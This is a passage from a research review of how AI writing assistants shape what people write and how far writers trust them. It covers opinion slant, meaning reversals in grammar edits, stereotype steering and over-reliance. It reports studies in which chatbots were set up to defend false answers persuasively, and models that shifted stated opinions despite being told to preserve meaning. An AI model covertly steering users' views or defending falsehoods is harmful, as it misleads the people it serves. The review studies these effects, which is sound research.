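Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use an ordinary chatbot, about half relied on it heavily. These heavy users' essays were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no firm opinion may be the most willing to let one write for them. The heavy users also noticed part of what they had lost, rating their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they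 were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

Abdulhai and colleagues also gave models 86 student essays from 2021, with an expert's comments on each, and found changes in meaning even when they asked the models only to correct grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. A student who skimmed the smoother sentence could easily miss the contradiction.

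In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, on posts and arguments about 13 disputed topics. They told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning, but every model shifted the opinions expressed on some topics. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favorable to every topic tested except atheism. Models from different companies tended to push in similar directions. No writers took part, so the study does not show how many would have noticed the changes.

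Ordinary assistants influence writing in different directions. They made political opinions seem more extreme in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but their use was associated with more neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues'. This may be because Röttger and colleagues gave the model the writer's position to argue, while someone who asks a chatbot to write about money and happiness may get both sides. Writers would therefore find it hard to correct for the influence with a single rule, such as always toning the text down.

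### Human editors and newer models

Editors, teachers and friends also change what people write, often without either side noticing. Few writers would say they had lost control because an editor suggested a topic. None of these experiments compared the assistant with a person making the same suggestions, so they cannot show that AI steers writers more than people do.

AI assistants may influence writers differently than human editors do. An editor usually comments after the writer has had some ideas, while inline suggestions appear during the pauses in which ideas form. Writers can also learn an editor's tastes and ask for reasons. An assistant is also always available. In *Inspo (2023)*, which offered story writers suggestions from both online workers and AI, writers used the AI much more often to check where their story was heading, perhaps because it answered faster.

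Scale matters too. Different editors pull writers in different directions, but one model may pull millions the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues show how this could add up on a social network where AI rewrites every post. In their model, each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their original opinion a weight of 20%, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.8. These numbers are invented. The first post moves only from 0.5 to 0.53. But readers move toward what they read, and the AI then shifts their posts as well, so opinions settle at the value x for which

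x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

This gives x ≈ 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the first. The larger shift is a reason for society to worry more about assistants than about editors, but it does not show that any one writer has less control.

The age of the models is a weaker objection. Bhat and colleagues' interviews and logs both involve GPT-3-based assistants, but Williams-Ceci's team found similar effects with GPT-4. Showing text at the cursor causes the interruptions, and a better model would not change that. Several interviewees accepted suggestions partly because they admired the prose, so better prose might increase the influence. But a newer model might infer what a writer wants to say more accurately and distract them less. No experiment described here tested inline suggestions from a model released in 2026.

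### Steering in fiction

Most of these writers were giving opinions, which a slanted assistant can shift toward one side. Novelists may care less about where an idea came from, and they can disown anything a character says. *Inspiration through Observation (2021)* found that people writing story sentences took content from machine-written examples they had only read, but that exercise was very different from ordinary fiction writing.

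In a study by Baumler and Daumé (2024), *When Stereotypes GTG*, 414 people each wrote seven very short stories on a phone. 340 of the participants wrote with one-word suggestions from Llama 2, a language model from 2023. In some stories the suggestions followed gender stereotypes, for instance by making a president a man, and in others they contradicted them. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for each female one.

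| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Suggestions against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Single-word suggestions that went against the stereotype were enough to bring doctors close to an even split between men and women. Stereotypical suggestions had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because most people would have written about a man anyway. People overrode suggestions that went against the stereotype more often than ones that followed it, and men remained more common throughout.

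The experiment shows that suggestions can steer fiction, but not that writers fail to notice. The stories could also be as short as 100 characters, and the writers had little reason to care whether an imaginary doctor was a man. A novelist who has written a character for two years would probably be harder to steer.

### When influence becomes a loss of control

A suggestion, like a book the writer has read, can change a text without taking away the writer's control. It makes more sense to say that writers have lost control when the influence affects something they wanted to decide themselves, they don't know about it, and they would object if they did.

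By this standard, the same suggestion can take control from one writer and not from another. A suggested plot turn might not trouble the novelist who told Reza and colleagues that their fiction was distinctive because of its sentences, but a suggested argument could matter a great deal to the non-fiction writer who guarded their ideas. The writer of the elephant story knew where the elephant came from and welcomed it.

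It is hard to find out whether writers would object to the influence, because it may have changed the standards they judge it by. P2 accepted the essay's move away from neutrality, but if the assistant had also changed P2's opinion, the approval came from that change. A good argument can also change someone's opinion without anyone calling it a loss of control, but people persuaded that way can usually say what convinced them. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the slant appeared from people's first sentences instead of building up as they read more arguments. In the *Science Advances* experiments, reading the AI's arguments as a list had less effect than writing with its suggestions. The arguments alone therefore probably don't explain the shift.

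The experiments on opinion writing provide good evidence that assistants influence writers and that many people don't notice a slant. They provide much less evidence about whether writers would object. Röttger and colleagues provide the most evidence on this question, but the writers they studied kept choosing the AI's text after a warning about effects they disliked.

### An experiment that would test this in fiction

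An experiment on fiction would have to measure separately whether writers are influenced, whether they notice and whether they object. Before starting a story of their own choosing, writers would record how they expected it to end and which decisions mattered most to them. The researchers would then randomly assign them to write alone, with an ordinary AI assistant, or with one whose suggestions leaned toward hopeful or bleak developments. Another group would get the same hopeful or bleak suggestions from a human co-writer, which would show whether AI steers writers more than a person does.

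Readers who did not know which group each story came from would rate how hopeful its ending was. Comparing whole groups would capture the effect of rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones, and would avoid the problem that a bleak story prompts bleak suggestions. The researchers could also measure how closely each story resembled a fixed set of suggestions, and score the stories written alone in the same way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* used this kind of baseline to account for similarities that would have occurred anyway.

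To test whether writers noticed the slant, the researchers would ask them which way the suggestions had leaned. This question is better than asking whether they were influenced, because it has a right answer. Some weeks later, the researchers would tell the writers about the slant, have them reread their original plans and let them rewrite the ending.

The experiment would need many more people than earlier studies of fiction. A common rule of thumb is that detecting a difference of d standard deviations four times out of five requires about 16/d² people per group. That would mean about 400 writers per group for an effect as small as the opinion shift in Jakesch and colleagues' survey, which was about 0.2, compared with 64 for an effect of 0.5.

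The case for lost control in fiction would be strong if the endings followed the slant, writers could not say which way it leaned, and many rewrote their endings after learning of it. If writers recognized the slant and kept their endings anyway, the suggestions would look more like the welcome surprises that some novelists found in GPT-2. If the endings did not differ between the hopeful and bleak groups, fiction writers would seem better protected than people writing about social media, at least against this kind of slant.

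## Whether writers learn which suggestions to trust

Experiments on AI writing rarely last more than an hour or two, and many participants are new to the tool. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day has more chance to learn, for example, that it trims sentences well but makes continuity errors in stories. If writers do learn such things, over-reliance may be mostly a problem for beginners.

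Experience helps only if it widens the gap between how often writers accept good suggestions and how often they accept bad ones. A wider gap would raise the sum of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

### Trust and confidence over one essay

Park and colleagues tracked trust most closely while people were writing. Their participants were native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month. They had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with GPT-4.1. On average, trust rose and self-efficacy fell by a little over 0.1 points each per exchange. People averaged between four and five exchanges, so each rating changed by about half a point over a typical essay.

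Most people's ratings barely changed. Park and colleagues grouped people by whether their ratings had moved at least two points, which was roughly the smallest change they could distinguish from noise.

| Pattern over the essay | Self-efficacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 57% | 76% |
| Ended at least 2 points lower | 27% | 1% |
| Ended at least 2 points higher | 4% | 16% |
| Fell, then recovered | 11% | 5% |
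| Rose, then fell back | 1% | 2% |

Only three people finished with trust at least two points below where it began. The limits of the scale explain some of this pattern. People with stable trust had started at almost 6 on average, and nobody who starts at 6 can rise by two points. Those whose trust increased had started at about 4. Initial self-efficacy also averaged about 6 in the three largest groups, so it could fall much further than it could rise. The first self-efficacy question was about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this essay, so someone who found the topic hard could record a drop that had little to do with the chatbot.

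The experiment cannot show whether trust became more accurate, because Park and colleagues did not measure how reliable the chatbot's replies were. GPT-4.1 could write a competent school essay, so a person whose trust rating rose from 4 to 6 may have dropped a needless doubt, or may have been impressed by well-written paragraphs that contained invented evidence. People whose trust increased asked for information more often than people whose trust was stable, and errors in such replies are hard to spot without checking other sources.

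People whose self-efficacy fell devoted a larger share of their requests to direct edits than people whose self-efficacy was stable. After asking for a draft or for edits, they also more often asked for edits next. People who lost confidence and then recovered it asked for feedback on their own text more often than those who ended with lower confidence. Park and colleagues compare this with research on teaching, which suggests that direct corrections make learners passive, while comments leave the revising to them.

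These are associations, so the cause could run the other way. Someone who has decided they can't fix a paragraph is likely to ask the chatbot to fix it. Or a difficult topic could both lower a person's confidence and make them want edits. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that only edits or one that only comments would help separate these explanations.

People whose self-efficacy fell also kept more of the chatbot's wording and ideas than people whose self-efficacy was stable, and they felt less like the author and less in control. Perceived and actual authorship were therefore both lower in this group on average, but that doesn't show that individuals could tell how much they had taken. People whose trust rose did not differ from people with stable trust on any of these measures, so a change in self-efficacy was a better indicator of reliance than a change in trust.

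The measure of shared wording can understate how much of an essay came from the chatbot, because it counts how much of the chatbot's new text reappears in the essay. Someone who asks for one draft and submits it unchanged will score close to 100%, while someone who asks for three very different drafts and submits one of them will score about a third, although the chatbot wrote both essays.

### Learning from a record of right and wrong answers

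To find out whether people learn how reliable an assistant is, experimenters need to control its reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with factual questions. People first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of these with a chatbot and answered those five again.

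In the first four chats, the experimenters told the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, to give it a track record. In the fifth chat, it always argued against the person's own answer. Only some people saw the correct answer after each chat.

In the first two experiments, which included 251 students, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the chatbot's advice on it was right about half the time. In the third, which included 420 students, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot's advice on it was always wrong. The table shows how many students switched to the chatbot's answer on the last question.

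| Experiment | Last question | Saw correct answers | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | | 48% |

People who got feedback learned a good deal from four chats that lasted little more than a minute each. The chatbot's record made no detectable difference when people got no feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

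The 67% who changed their answers were following wrong advice. After seeing the chatbot proved right four times, they gave up a correct answer that they had been very sure of. Among people who had the same four chats but never saw the answers, only 38% did. Feedback had taught people how reliable the chatbot usually was, and on this question that made their decisions worse. Their RSR was 0.33, compared with 0.62 for people who got no feedback.

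They weren't foolish, since the chatbot's record contained no warning signs. But such a record shows only how often an assistant is right. Writers would benefit more from knowing where it goes wrong, which is what Lee and See meant by specific trust. Jones and colleagues did not tie the chatbot's errors to any subject, so people had no such pattern to learn.

The records were also unusually clear, since few writers will use an assistant that is always right or always wrong. Intermediate levels of reliability are harder to tell apart. Even with feedback, the 80% and 61% in the first experiment did not differ significantly.

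The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online. On the first question where they disagreed with their adviser, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. By the last question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show that the adviser's record had an effect. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see proof of errors. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that most participants began with high trust and kept it. If Jones and colleagues are right, writers who get no feedback will keep trusting the assistant as much as they did at first.

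In the third experiment, 17% of people who saw only a one-line message giving the chatbot's answer switched answers on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An inline suggestion also comes without an argument, so writers may find it easier to refuse than a chatbot's explanation. However, it usually arrives before the writer has settled on a sentence, whereas the people shown the one-line message already had an answer to defend.

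The participants in these experiments weren't writing, and they earned no more for being right. People with something at stake might have paid more attention to the chatbot's record.

### Doubting a suggestion without doubting the assistant

People who got no feedback still noticed some of the bad advice. In the first four chats of the third experiment, a chatbot that disagreed with them changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had heard only false arguments, and had resisted many of them, were no more skeptical on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A writer could similarly reject bad suggestions repeatedly, treating each as an isolated mistake, and trust the next one just as much.

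In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people's behavior changed while their trust hardly did. Here, what people said about the chatbot sometimes changed when their behavior did not. In the second experiment, people whose chatbot was always wrong gave higher estimates of its errors than people whose chatbot was always right, but they followed it just as often. In the first experiment, people who had seen the chatbot proved wrong four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still took its advice. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer. To do that here, people only had to keep the answer they already had.

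Asking the assistant about a doubtful claim may not help either, because an assistant that defends its mistakes can turn a justified doubt into more trust. In one task in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, using a chatbot that gave a false ranking and had instructions to defend it. Some people who ended up relying on it heavily had first paused and then typed objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me".

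Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Both findings rely on questionnaires, only students were asked whether they enjoyed thinking hard, and few people rated their expertise as advanced, so the findings are weak evidence of how a professional editor would do.

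### Knowing how the assistant works

An explanation might teach writers which suggestions to trust, even though unguided experience doesn't. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Each had 15 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job, or 20 if they asked. Pressing Tab brought up five suggestions from a GPT-3.5 model, two of which contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

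Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. They learned that a language model continues the text in the editor, that the program filters and trims the results before showing them, and that different opening sentences lead to different suggestions. A short test confirmed that they understood the tool's workings better than the first group did.

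People who had watched the longer video wrote letters with more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, although Rismani and colleagues had expected the video to help them catch the mistakes. The difference was d = 0.67. If error rates follow a bell curve, a random letter from the longer-video group would have a higher error rate than a random letter from the other group about 68% of the time. The two groups' letters did not differ significantly in relevance, flow or tone.

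Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool may have made people trust it too much. The group with the longer video also found the tool easier to use, though this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The video's content may also have contributed, since someone who hears that a program filters its suggestions could reasonably assume that it has removed the bad ones. The video explained how the tool produced text but not how often the text would be wrong. A warning that two suggestions in five contained a mistake would probably have been more useful.

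The main experiment doesn't establish that explanations do harm, partly because a pilot with eight people had the opposite result. In the pilot, mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew only how to use the tool, and in 11% of those accepted by people who knew how it worked. Choosing at random would have given about 40%, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes. The pilot was very small, but the reversal suggests that the effect isn't stable.

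The analysis of accepted mistakes in the main experiment was exploratory, and Rismani and colleagues did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The group with the longer video accepted more flawed suggestions per word of their letters. A larger share of the suggestions they accepted were flawed, too, but that difference was not statistically significant. They may have accepted more flawed suggestions because they were less careful, or partly because they accepted more suggestions of every kind.

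By chance, that group also had fewer native English speakers, 42% compared with 67%. Grammarly counts a writer's own mistakes along with those from the tool, so the letters might have differed even without any suggestions. Rismani and colleagues found no clear effect of native language on the acceptance of flawed suggestions. But an effect could easily go undetected in an experiment with 48 people, and that check does not cover mistakes the writers made themselves.

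Tiredness is another possibility. People who had watched the longer video did worse on one very easy question, which asked whether the tool "does not rely on AI". Rismani and colleagues think these people misread the question, perhaps partly because their video was longer. People who miss the word "not" might also miss a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.

Both groups reported a strong sense of control. In interviews they said this was because they could decide when to ask for suggestions, reject all of them, and edit whatever they accepted. Everyone had noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. But the group that left more errors in its letters felt about as much in control as the other group, so people's sense of control did not indicate how well they were checking.

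Current models rarely misspell words, so the experiment mainly tests whether people check what they accept. It doesn't support the idea that a lesson on language models will make writers more careful. In the *Science Advances* experiments, warnings about a slanted assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's opinions either. Neither result rules out more specific training, in which writers practice on examples of the mistakes their own assistant tends to make.

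### How the text appears on the screen

Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to reliability. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing fiction for a young adult blog or documents for a tourist agency. When they pressed a button, a prepared continuation appeared in one of five presentation styles. The researchers paired texts with styles at random, so that no style had better texts on average. People rated each on scales from −2 to 2.

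| How the text appeared | Words per minute | Trustworthiness | Quality of the text | Seemed human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Backwards, from the last letter | 600 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Letters in random order | 600 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

People trusted the AI less when the text appeared backwards or in random order. The differences in trust among slow, medium and fast speeds could be due to chance. People rated text slightly higher in quality when it appeared at medium speed than when it appeared slowly or fast, which is a more practical finding because ordinary writing tools don't display text backwards. The style of presentation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trust and 2% in perceived quality.

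People also read meaning into how fast the text appeared. One said slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the answer seem more accurate. Others thought text appearing in random order was more creative, although the finished texts were no different. A writer who likes strange suggestions might therefore think the words are stranger than they are because of how they were displayed.

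The participants imagined themselves as writers and never had to accept or reject anything, so Zhou and colleagues measured trust rather than reliance. Even so, trust changed while the quality of the text stayed the same. If a writer trusts their assistant more after an update, the new version may be better, or it may only be more pleasant to watch.

### Signs of over-reliance in what people do

Researchers can also look for over-reliance in how people work. Liu and colleagues recorded their 77 participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and cut each session into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds. They used a program to group similar stretches, then checked which groups came from people whose answers contained more of the planted false information.

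| Task | People who relied heavily | People who relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Ranking survival items | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Summarizing an article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Placed the cursor carefully and changed particular words |

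People who relied less on the chatbot also tended to read the instructions or the article before turning to it. Several described having an outline or a rough idea first. Two said they had mostly written the summary themselves and then added some of the chatbot's sentences. The summary is the task closest to ordinary writing, and people could check every claim against the article on their screen, so those who pasted the whole reply could have found the errors but did not check for them.

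These habits indicate over-reliance only because the chatbot was wrong. Pasting an accurate summary would have saved time without making the writing less accurate. Liu and colleagues also point out that the 15-minute limit, low motivation or lack of knowledge could produce the same behavior, and that they have too little data to predict who is over-relying. Some of the patterns come from very few people, with only nine behind the finding about pausing before an objection. The repeated requests for edits that Park and colleagues observed look like a similar habit, but their study had no planted errors, so it can't show whether those people relied on the chatbot too much.

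The signs would be even harder to interpret in fiction. Liu and colleagues expect over-reliance in creative writing to show up less as factual errors than as reduced creativity or text that resembles everyone else's. A novelist who pastes six paragraphs in a minute may be letting the AI write the book or may be collecting material to cut the next day, and a log of one session would look the same in both cases.

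Having an idea before reading the AI's reply may be the most useful of these habits for a fiction writer, because it gives them something to compare with the suggestion. Writers who work reactively have no such idea to compare. Measures such as RSR also require the writer to have a first answer. No experiment has shown that planning first causes people to judge suggestions better, and careful people may be more likely to do both.

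### The feedback that fiction writers get

Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, depend on many causes at once, or never come. Fiction writers face all three problems. An editor may read a novel a year after the writer accepted a suggestion and then comment on the pacing of a whole chapter. Magazines rarely explain why they reject a story, so a writer who accepted 40 suggestions in it cannot tell from the rejection which were mistakes.

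Writers can spot some errors immediately, such as a suggestion that has a player lacing up shoes the team has just thrown away. After enough of these errors, they can learn not to rely on the assistant for continuity. They can also tell quickly whether asking for suggestions gets them writing again, which was all that the novelist who compared suggestions to flipping a coin needed to know. Fiction writers can therefore learn when an assistant is worth consulting, but it is much harder for them to learn whether the fluent sentences they kept have made the story better.

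Rereading helps, but writers judge the sentence with the same taste that led them to accept it. If the suggestion also changed what they wanted from the scene, they will probably still approve of it a month later. A writing group comes closer to the feedback that Jones and colleagues provided, because its members comment on particular lines within days and can do so without knowing which lines came from the assistant. But readers disagree about fiction far more than about physics, so a single comment is weak evidence.

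Suppose readers think that 60% of an assistant's suggestions for dialogue improve a story, but 40% of its suggestions for description do. For percentages near 50%, one standard deviation is about 50 points, so this 20-point gap is 0.4 standard deviations. By the same rule of thumb as for the experiment on fiction, 16/d², a writer would need about 100 judgments about dialogue and another 100 about description to detect the gap.

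Jones and colleagues' participants could learn from four answers because their chatbot was always right or always wrong. A novelist might judge 200 suggestions over the course of a book, but the developer could well have replaced the model by then, and the novelist would have to find out which lessons still applied.

Writers can form useful hunches without statistical certainty. An experienced novelist may notice after five bad lines that an assistant is weak at dialogue. But the novelist may also see a weakness that isn't there and find it equally convincing. Without feedback from anyone else, it is hard to tell a real weakness from an imagined one.

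### What a long-term study would need to measure

Park and colleagues call for research that follows people over many sessions, since a single essay cannot show whether changes in trust and self-efficacy last. Such research would also need to compare writers' trust with the quality of the suggestions. The journals that the professionals kept during their eight weeks with Wordcraft recorded what they thought of its suggestions, but not whether their trust came to match the suggestions' quality.

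A better study could follow fiction writers for six months as they worked on their own projects with an assistant whose model did not change. Each week, readers would compare short passages with and without a suggestion the writer had accepted or rejected, without knowing which version the writer had chosen. Half of the writers, chosen at random, would see the readers' judgments within days, and the rest would see them only at the end.

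The main result would be the gap between how often writers accepted suggestions that readers liked and how often they accepted ones that readers disliked. If experience alone teaches writers which suggestions to trust, the gap should widen in both groups. If writers need feedback, it should widen only among those who saw the readers' verdicts. If acceptance rose equally for good and bad suggestions, writers would have come to trust the assistant more without getting better at judging its suggestions. The researchers should calculate the gap separately for dialogue, description and plot, because a writer might learn to judge only one of them well.

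The researchers could get the writers' consent at the start to unannounced changes, then replace the model halfway through with one that was worse at dialogue. They could then see how long the writers took to notice and whether the writers wrongly lost trust in its descriptions too.

Writers would also produce a short piece without AI at the beginning and end, and rate how confident they were of doing it well. This would show whether a fall in self-efficacy reflected worse writing or only that writers were comparing themselves with a faster, more fluent machine. The study would also need a group that wrote without AI throughout, since six months of work on a novel can lower a writer's confidence even when no AI is involved.

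Readers' verdicts are only a substitute for a right answer. A novelist may have good reason to keep a sentence that most readers dislike, and one who learned to accept whatever the panel preferred might end up writing blander books. The writers would therefore also need to judge the same passages, months later and without knowing which words came from the assistant. If a writer's choices moved closer to the panel's verdicts but further from their own later judgments, the writer would have learned from the feedback to follow the panel's taste over their own.

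## Whether strange suggestions improve the finished writing

People who like strange suggestions say they are enjoyable, give writers ideas, and improve the finished writing. Strange suggestions include incoherent ones as well as ones that make sense but that the writer would not have expected. Writers' own reports are good evidence of enjoyment, weaker evidence of where an idea came from, and little evidence of whether a story improved, because writers are judging their own work. To judge improvement, other people have to read the stories without knowing how they were written.

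The novelists and students who praised GPT-2's odd suggestions mostly said they enjoyed them and got ideas from them. A few experiments have gone beyond such accounts, though some measured only what people thought of the suggestions.

### Randomness and originality

Roemmele and Gordon (2018), in *Automated Assistance for Creative Writing with an RNN Language Model*, varied the temperature of a story-writing tool. When people typed a command, a small neural network trained on 8,032 books of fiction added a suggested sentence to their story. The researchers randomly assigned 139 people to a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0. Participants wrote about anything they liked for at least 15 minutes, then rated the suggestions from 1 to 5.

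| | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 3.42 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Coherent with the story | 2.46 | 1.97 | Yes |
| Entertaining | 3.46 | 3.56 | No |
| Original | 3.31 | 3.65 | No |
| Made the story easier to write | 3.14 | 2.29 | Yes |
| Influenced the writing | 3.59 | 2.60 | Yes |
| Helpful overall | 3.20 | 2.43 | Yes |

More randomness made the suggestions clearly less coherent and less helpful, but not clearly more original or entertaining. The gap in originality may still be real, since an experiment with about 70 people in each group would often fail to detect a difference of a third of a point.

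The influence ratings are stronger evidence against the idea that strange suggestions inspire writers, because people said the more random sentences had influenced their writing a full point less. But they may not have counted ideas that came to them while deleting a sentence, and Roemmele and Gordon point out that a suggestion can be stimulating even if the writer changes most of it. The suggestions were also rather incoherent even at the lower temperature, so the experiment compared strange suggestions with stranger ones, and nobody rated the finished stories.

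Machine-written examples did help people write in *Inspiration through Observation*, a later study by Roemmele. The task was to turn a list of words into a sentence, according to RWS's *Using Linguistic AI for Idea Elaboration in Creative Writing*. The model had learned to do the same task, so the result is better evidence for showing writers good examples than for showing them strange ones.

### Stories built on GPT-2's ideas

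Wu, Yu and An (2022), in *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond*, had the finished texts rated. Second-year students at a Chinese university wrote design fiction about work in 2040. Design fiction imagines a future technology to provoke discussion of its consequences. Twenty students used a Chinese version of GPT-2 and 25 wrote alone. The students with AI wrote a description of a character's goal that ended with "Therefore, I", and received five continuations from which to develop a plot.

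Fourteen of the 20 students took their story's direction from one of the AI's ideas. In one story, people could sell their dreams, and the narrator wanted sweeter ones. The AI suggested "I collect dreams from others". The student turned this into a story about someone who talks to kind people to improve their dreams and comes to enjoy the conversations more than the money. One rater called it "a great creative idea".

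The students enjoyed the process, and 18 of the 20 said their favorite part involved the AI. On average, they agreed that it had made their imagination richer. But the five raters, graduate students in design or literature, gave the AI group's stories lower average scores on every measure. Each average covers 25 stories, rated on scales from 1 to 5.

| | With GPT-2 | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 2.91 | 3.51 |
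| Provocativeness | 3.31 | 3.57 |
| Plausibility | 2.88 | 3.34 |
| Creativity | 3.07 | 3.24 |
| Concreteness | 2.83 | 3.36 |

The ratings therefore don't fully support the abstract's claim that responding to the AI's messy texts can make writing richer and more creative. The gap in creativity is only about 0.15 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The gap in writing quality is about half a standard deviation. Wu and colleagues say they tested the differences for significance but don't report the results.

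The groups also differed before the writing began. Everyone who wrote alone was taking a course in English technical writing, while those in the AI group were volunteers who already had a private way around China's restrictions on Google. The lower ratings therefore don't show that GPT-2 made the stories worse. Still, the students' enthusiasm was a poor guide to what readers would think. If the AI did cause the difference, it seems to have harmed clarity and detail more than invention, perhaps because students spent their effort making sense of the continuations.

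### A partner that disagrees

A coherent assistant can still disrupt a writer's plans. In *When AI Says No*, Bouter and Saunders (2025) tested whether criticism from an AI would lead to more creative stories than approval. They gave 22 people a short story without its ending and asked each for three possible endings. The language model Llama 3.1 then commented on each ending, playing devil's advocate with some people and being agreeable with the others. Everyone then wrote three more endings, and three experts in literature, linguistics and the performing arts ranked these 66 new endings by creativity.

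All three experts tended to rank the endings from the devil's advocate group higher, but the difference was significant for only one expert. For the average ranking, the p-value was 0.111 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.22. The experts did not rank the endings that people wrote before the AI commented, so one group may have had better writers from the start.

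People also found the disagreeable assistant somewhat harder to use and tended to feel more anxious with it. Bouter and Saunders call their results on creativity inconclusive and note that several people wanted more time with the AI. Even a clear benefit would have supported strange suggestions only indirectly, because criticism gives the writer a reason to change something, such as an ending that is too neat. A strange suggestion, such as a sentence about an elephant, doesn't give a reason.

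### What fluent suggestions do for a story

Strange suggestions should also be compared with ordinary ones, which can improve stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each person to write without AI, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning anything about the use of AI.

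| Change compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitable for the audience and publishable as a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the group, as a share of the range among people writing alone | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Readers also found the stories written with access to AI more enjoyable and more likely to contain a plot twist. A suggestion therefore doesn't need to be incoherent to surprise readers. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups, so those ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

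The benefits went mainly to people who scored low on a creativity test in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. For people with the highest scores, AI ideas made little difference. This may help explain why accomplished novelists, who could already think of ideas at least as good, complained that fluent suggestions were bland. Odd suggestions might have offered them something that sensible ones did not, but Doshi and Hauser did not test odd suggestions.

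Many skilled writers ask for stranger suggestions. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) had 17 students from master's programs in creative writing produce 30 stories with GPT-3.5. The model wrote a first draft from the student's plot, then answered requests in a chat. The students complained of clichés, repetition and endings that taught a lesson. One had to ask the model to rewrite a horror story so that its alligators were "not kind but unreadable and neutral". Another recalled a teacher's remark that the best fiction is "the opposite of autocomplete".

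In half of the stories, students kept less than 35% of the model's first draft. They tended to keep its suggestions when they asked for help with wording, such as a better name than Suzanne, and to reject them when they asked for help with plot. One student said strange images worked better than clichés and asked for a "random outcome" feature. Without that feature, the student planned to generate text in bulk and keep the few "gems". These comments suggest that some trained writers want more strangeness, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not build the feature or have anyone rate the stories.

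The finished writing also depends on how the writer uses the model. In an experiment on advertising copy, Chen and Chan compared a model that drafted text for people to refine with one that gave feedback on text people had written. *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) reports that people who started from the model's draft stayed close to it and wrote more similar texts, which was especially harmful for experts.

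Wu and colleagues think incoherence could help writers, because they might copy a flawless text but would have to rework a messy one. Their results give this idea limited support. One student took 74% of a story's words directly from GPT-2, and most students let its text set the direction of their story. Writers can also fixate on the idea in a suggestion even when the wording is too odd to copy.

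### Similar stories from newer models

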